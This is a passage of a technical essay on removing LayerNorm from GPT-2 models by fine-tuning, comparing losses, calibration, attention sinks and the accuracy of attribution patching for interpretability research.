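Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, showed that removing the normalizations one by one is not essential. They blend LayerNorm with a fixed linear map in every layer at the same time:

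$$g\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,(x-\mu)\odot\tilde\gamma+\beta.$$

The gate $g$ starts at 1, which gives ordinary LayerNorm, and falls smoothly to 0 during training. Just before $g$ starts to fall, $c$ is set by a least-squares fit of the linear map to the normalized vectors. This fit gives long vectors more weight than a simple average does. For $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ with the gain at 1, it amounts to dividing by 5.89, while a simple average would give 5.30.

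### The cost in validation loss

Fine-tuning on OpenWebText improves a model's performance on that dataset, so a comparison with the original GPT-2 alone would hide some of the performance lost by removing LayerNorm. For each model, Baroni and colleagues therefore trained a control that kept LayerNorm and used the same number of steps and learning rates, but no auxiliary loss. They measured cross-entropy loss on held-out OpenWebText and on a filtered version of The Pile, a more varied collection of text.

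| Model | OpenWebText: original | Fine-tuned | LN-free | Filtered Pile: original | Fine-tuned | LN-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, every LN-free model has a lower loss than the original, but its loss is 0.014 to 0.067 higher than the control's. On the filtered Pile, the LN-free models' losses are 0.025 to 0.096 higher than the originals'. Removing LayerNorm accounts for only part of this increase. GPT-2 Large's loss rises by 0.081, but ordinary fine-tuning alone raises it by 0.073, and removing LayerNorm adds only 0.009.

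Heimersheim's best LN-free GPT-2 Small had a loss 0.05 higher than the control on The Pile. He estimated from scaling laws that this is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, its accuracy was 29.5%, compared with 30.0% for the control. He considers this drop in performance acceptable in a model for interpretability research, but would not expect anyone to accept it in a production model.

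Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the gap, but it stayed about the same. They suggest that LayerNorm gives a small, persistent benefit that more training cannot replace. Results from Kanavalau and colleagues leave some doubt about this, because their fully LN-free GPT-2 Large reached a loss of 2.623 on OpenWebText, practically equal to the control's 2.624. This single match is weak evidence, though, because their other three models kept a gap of 0.03 to 0.06, and they report losses from the end of training, while Baroni and colleagues chose earlier checkpoints.

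### Failures on unfamiliar text

Baroni and colleagues found that their models had very high losses on some tokens in The Pile that never occur in their copy of OpenWebText, such as tabs, double line breaks and control characters. They created the filtered Pile by removing every sequence that contained such a token. On the unfiltered Pile, removing LayerNorm hurts performance more in the larger models. The last two columns show the models of Kanavalau and colleagues, first with only the final LayerNorm kept and then with none.

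| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | LN-free (Baroni and colleagues) | Gated, final LN kept | Gated, LN-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.845 | 2.851 | 2.885 | 2.838 | 2.833 |
| Medium | 2.516 | 2.575 | 2.658 | 2.594 | 2.625 |
| Large | 2.532 | 2.623 | 2.750 | 2.786 | 2.654 |
| XL | 2.444 | 2.467 | 130.220 | 2.530 | 2.650 |

Baroni and colleagues' LN-free models have higher loss than their controls, by 0.03 for Small, 0.08 for Medium and 0.13 for Large. The XL model's average loss is 130, solely because of three of the 10,000 test sequences. Its median loss is 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. In all three sequences, the loss first exceeds 50 right after a line break, at a form feed, a tab or another line break. It later reaches as much as 5 million. For the average over 10.2 million tokens to reach 130, the loss in those three sequences must average more than 400,000 per token.

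The final LayerNorm makes such losses impossible. Its output, before the gain and bias, has a length of at most $\sqrt d$, so the logits are bounded however long the residual stream becomes. With a constant denominator, a stream 100,000 times as long produces logits 100,000 times as large, and the model can assign the correct token a probability of almost zero.

Kanavalau and colleagues describe another way the final normalization controls the size of the logits. As the cancellation of Gradient × Input scores implies, lengthening the final stream without changing its direction does not change the loss, so training does not directly push the stream to grow. Without that normalization, lengthening the stream scales up all the logits, which lowers the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest logit. Kanavalau and colleagues call this growth "logit chasing" and observed it in small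 models trained without a final normalization.

Kanavalau and colleagues use an auxiliary loss with a fixed target to prevent all tokens from growing together. The loss used by Baroni and colleagues makes tokens more alike but allows this growth, because its target is an average over the current batch. The XL models by Kanavalau and colleagues, whether fully LN-free or with a final LayerNorm, don't show the extreme losses on The Pile. The fixed target may be the reason, but their removal schedule also differed.

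### Confidence, first tokens and attention sinks

The LN-free model behaves differently from the original despite its similar loss. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues measured an average output entropy of 2.86 for the original and 2.53 for the LN-free model, so the LN-free model is more confident. It is also less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of about 0.034, compared with 0.019 for the original. The preprint prints the original's value as 0.0019 but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. Fine-tuning itself may account for part of these differences, because the original was not fine-tuned.

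The confidence neurons stop working in LN-free models, which fits the drop in entropy. But Baroni and colleagues think the drop is too large for this to be the only cause. They suggest attention and MLP layers may also handle uncertainty less well when their inputs vary more in size. Logit chasing could also contribute, although smaller logits lower the loss on tokens where the model is confidently wrong.

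The norm of the residual stream at the first token of the prompt also changes. In the original GPT-2 Medium, it grows from about 500 to 3,600 at attention layer 3 and is close to ten times the norm at other positions. In the LN-free model, it stays between about 300 and 500 in all layers, as it does at other positions. The auxiliary loss encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without that loss, and Heimersheim saw it in his LN-free GPT-2 Small.

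Researchers have linked these large norms to attention sinks, which are first tokens that attract heavy attention from many heads regardless of the token's content. Baroni and colleagues found that 55.3% of heads in the original GPT-2 Medium give the first token at least 30% of their attention, compared with 45.3% in the LN-free model. Most of the sinks survive without the large norms, so the model must have some other way of directing attention to the first position.

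With LayerNorm, a token whose residual stream has ten times the norm of another's receives a tenth of the gradient through that normalization. The LN-free model scales the gradient by the same factor at every position. Attribution scores at the first position can therefore differ greatly between the two models even if the later layers use that position in the same way.

### The attribution patching test

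Removing LayerNorm makes direct logit attribution exact. With a constant final denominator, the bias and everything else in the stream cancel when we subtract the output without a component from the output with it:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(r)\,W_U-\mathrm{FakeLN}(r-c)\,W_U=\left(\frac{Pc}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma\right)W_U.$$

Here $r$ is the final residual stream, $c$ is the component's output and $P$ is the centring matrix. The right-hand side is the DLA score. Baroni and colleagues measured an error about half the size of the direct effect in GPT-2 Small. Once LayerNorm is removed, the error falls to 0%, as it must for any linear map. This confirms that the removal code works, but not that the scores are correct for the original model.

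Removing LayerNorm was not certain to improve attribution patching's estimates, because the gradient also passes through attention and the MLPs. Baroni and colleagues expected an improvement because Nanda had singled out LayerNorm as a particularly difficult nonlinearity for the method. They compared the original, fine-tuned control and LN-free versions of GPT-2 Small on 480 IOI prompts with different names, places and objects. They paired each prompt with versions containing the names in every possible order, and kept the length and name positions the same across all prompts.

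They patched the residual stream before each of the 12 layers, one position at a time, inserting the clean activation into the corrupted run. Nanda had found attribution patching especially poor there. The metric was a normalized logit difference. For each layer, they added up the absolute errors of attribution patching over all positions, and subtracted the total for the LN-free model from the total for the fine-tuned control. A positive difference means removing LayerNorm made the estimates more accurate.

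The estimates became slightly worse, with an average change over layers of −0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.082. Treating the 12 layers as independent measurements gives a standard error of about 0.024, so the average is compatible with no change. The uncertainty is probably larger, because neighbouring layers' streams share most of their content. The estimates also looked very similar in all three models. The ICLR version keeps the conclusion that accuracy does not significantly improve.

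### Whether other nonlinearities dominate

Baroni and colleagues infer that the main source of error must be elsewhere, such as the softmax or the MLPs. The control makes their inference more convincing, since ordinary fine-tuning cannot explain the lack of improvement. But the test covers only one small model, one task and one kind of activation.

IOI is a mild test of LayerNorm because swapping two names tends to change the denominators little. If the two final streams have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the full gradient misses only 5% of the effect at the last normalization. If the normalized metric runs from 0 to 1, removing that error would improve the estimate at the final position by 0.05, which is hard to distinguish from no change when layers vary by 0.082. The benefit could be larger for a task that changes the stream's length or a patch that deletes a component.

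The choice of activation also matters. Patching the entire residual stream changes the input to every later attention layer and MLP, and each responds nonlinearly. The test did not include the first MLP layer, the other place where Nanda's estimates were bad.

Errors from different sources can also cancel. Suppose the true effect of a patch is 1, the division adds an error of −0.3, and the MLPs add an error of +0.2. The estimate is 0.9, with an absolute error of 0.1. Removing the division changes the estimate to 1.2 and doubles the absolute error to 0.2, even though the division was the larger source of error. Baroni and colleagues measured total absolute errors, so they could not have detected such cancellation.

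Finally, fine-tuning may shift the error to other parts of the model. Without the division, the remaining layers receive inputs whose norms vary more, and their weights adapt. If an MLP learns to do some of what LayerNorm did, its response to a patch may become more nonlinear. The fine-tuned control does not rule this out, because it never had to adapt to a missing denominator.

An experiment on the original GPT-2 could avoid this problem by patching each activation while keeping every later LayerNorm denominator at its stored value, then comparing the result with the frozen gradient's estimate. Any remaining error would come from attention, the MLPs and the metric. If that error were about as large as the error of ordinary attribution patching, it would support Baroni and colleagues' conclusion. The models in which Kanavalau and colleagues kept only the final LayerNorm could also show whether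 that LayerNorm causes more error than the earlier ones.

### How this fits with RelP

RelP also treats the denominators as constants, yet in GPT-2 Small it correlates much better with residual-stream patching than ordinary gradients do. This is consistent with the result for LN-free models if most of the error comes from the activation gates. RelP freezes those gates, while removing LayerNorm doesn't change how gradients handle them.

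The MLPs are a more likely cause than the softmax of the ordinary gradient's low correlation with the true effects in GPT-2 Small. Baroni and colleagues name both nonlinearities, but RelP reached its high correlation for this model without changing the gradient through the softmax.

The two experiments also used different measures of accuracy. The RelP experiment used correlation, which ignores the scale of the scores, whereas Baroni and colleagues measured absolute errors. RelP could therefore improve the correlation without reducing the absolute errors. RelP's largest gains were also for the outputs of MLP layers, which the test on LN-free models did not include.

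RelP changes the estimate but keeps the original model, so its target is still the effect with recomputed denominators, whereas removing LayerNorm changes both the estimate and the target. Applying RelP's rule for activation gates to the LN-free GPT-2 Small would help explain why RelP raises the correlation in the original model. If the rule raised the correlation by as much in the LN-free model, the gates would be the main reason for the gain.

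### What the scores say about the original model

Attribution scores from an LN-free model apply to the original only if fine-tuning left the components involved largely unchanged. Heimersheim wrote that he did not know whether findings would transfer, though he was somewhat encouraged that other interpretability techniques had transferred successfully. In his blog post, he expected many similarities because fine-tuning had taken only an hour, but also some differences because the model's norms and loss had changed. Baroni and colleagues accept the LN-free models as proxies for the originals, but advise caution because the models' internals are similar but not identical.

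The patching results on IOI suggest that information about the names takes roughly the same route through GPT-2 Small with and without LayerNorm. GPT-2 Medium also has the same top three confidence neurons in both versions, but they no longer work in the LN-free one. Matching weights or activations are therefore not enough to show that an attribution score transfers between the two versions.

If a head copies a name from one position to another in the LN-free model, it probably does so in the original too, because a few hundred steps of fine-tuning put little pressure on the model to rebuild that mechanism elsewhere. Findings about confidence, the first token or the size of an effect are less likely to transfer, because these are known to differ between the two models. A researcher can check any component by patching it in both models. Patching every head would also show how well the overall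 ranking of heads transfers.

Because GPT-2 adapts so easily to losing LayerNorm, Heimersheim argued that freezing the denominator, as many researchers do, probably does not hide important behaviour in the original model. He also noted that GPT-2 fails completely if one replaces the denominators without fine-tuning. The argument has two weaknesses. First, a network may have used a mechanism that it can learn to do without, as the confidence neurons used the denominator. Second, fine-tuning tests whether the model can work with one constant for all tokens, which is not what researchers do when they freeze the denominator.

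The LN-free model might stay closer to the original if it were trained to reproduce the original's probabilities for all tokens instead of only predicting the next token in the text, as one reader of Heimersheim's post suggested. This would penalize the LN-free model for becoming more confident than the original. The internals could still differ, because different networks can compute the same probabilities in different ways.

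### Beyond GPT-2

No one has yet shown that removal by fine-tuning works for a large model of a more recent design. Baroni and colleagues started on the Pythia models but say they ran out of time. In their ICLR slides, they list as open questions whether removal generalizes "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)" and what causes the overconfidence and the instability. The mention of Pythia suggests some further work on those models, but the slides give no results for it.

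The evidence for RMSNorm comes from much smaller models. Kanavalau and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple short stories, and phased out the normalization during pretraining. The models had 8 layers and the gated MLPs common in newer language models. When they kept the final RMSNorm, the loss was 0.7% to 1.5% higher than in ordinary models of the same size. When they removed it too, the loss was 0.8% to 1.8% higher, although the figure for the 9-million-parameter model excludes one of six runs, which ended with an unusually high loss.

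None of these models relied on normalization for a full training run, so they do not show that one can remove it from a finished model such as Llama. Kanavalau and colleagues also did not test the extreme activations that occur in large language models. A single constant fits such activations worst, and the failures of GPT-2 XL on The Pile show how large the errors can be.

Other researchers have replaced LayerNorm with the elementwise function $\tanh(\alpha x)$, where $\alpha$ is learned, and trained models that perform competitively. This avoids the shared denominator, so a component no longer changes the scale of every entry in the stream. But as Baroni and colleagues point out, the function is still nonlinear. If several components write to the same entry, the effect of each depends on the others, and when the entry is large, the gradient through the tanh is close to zero. Attribution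 patching on such a model would still be approximate, although there would be one fewer kind of interaction to account for.
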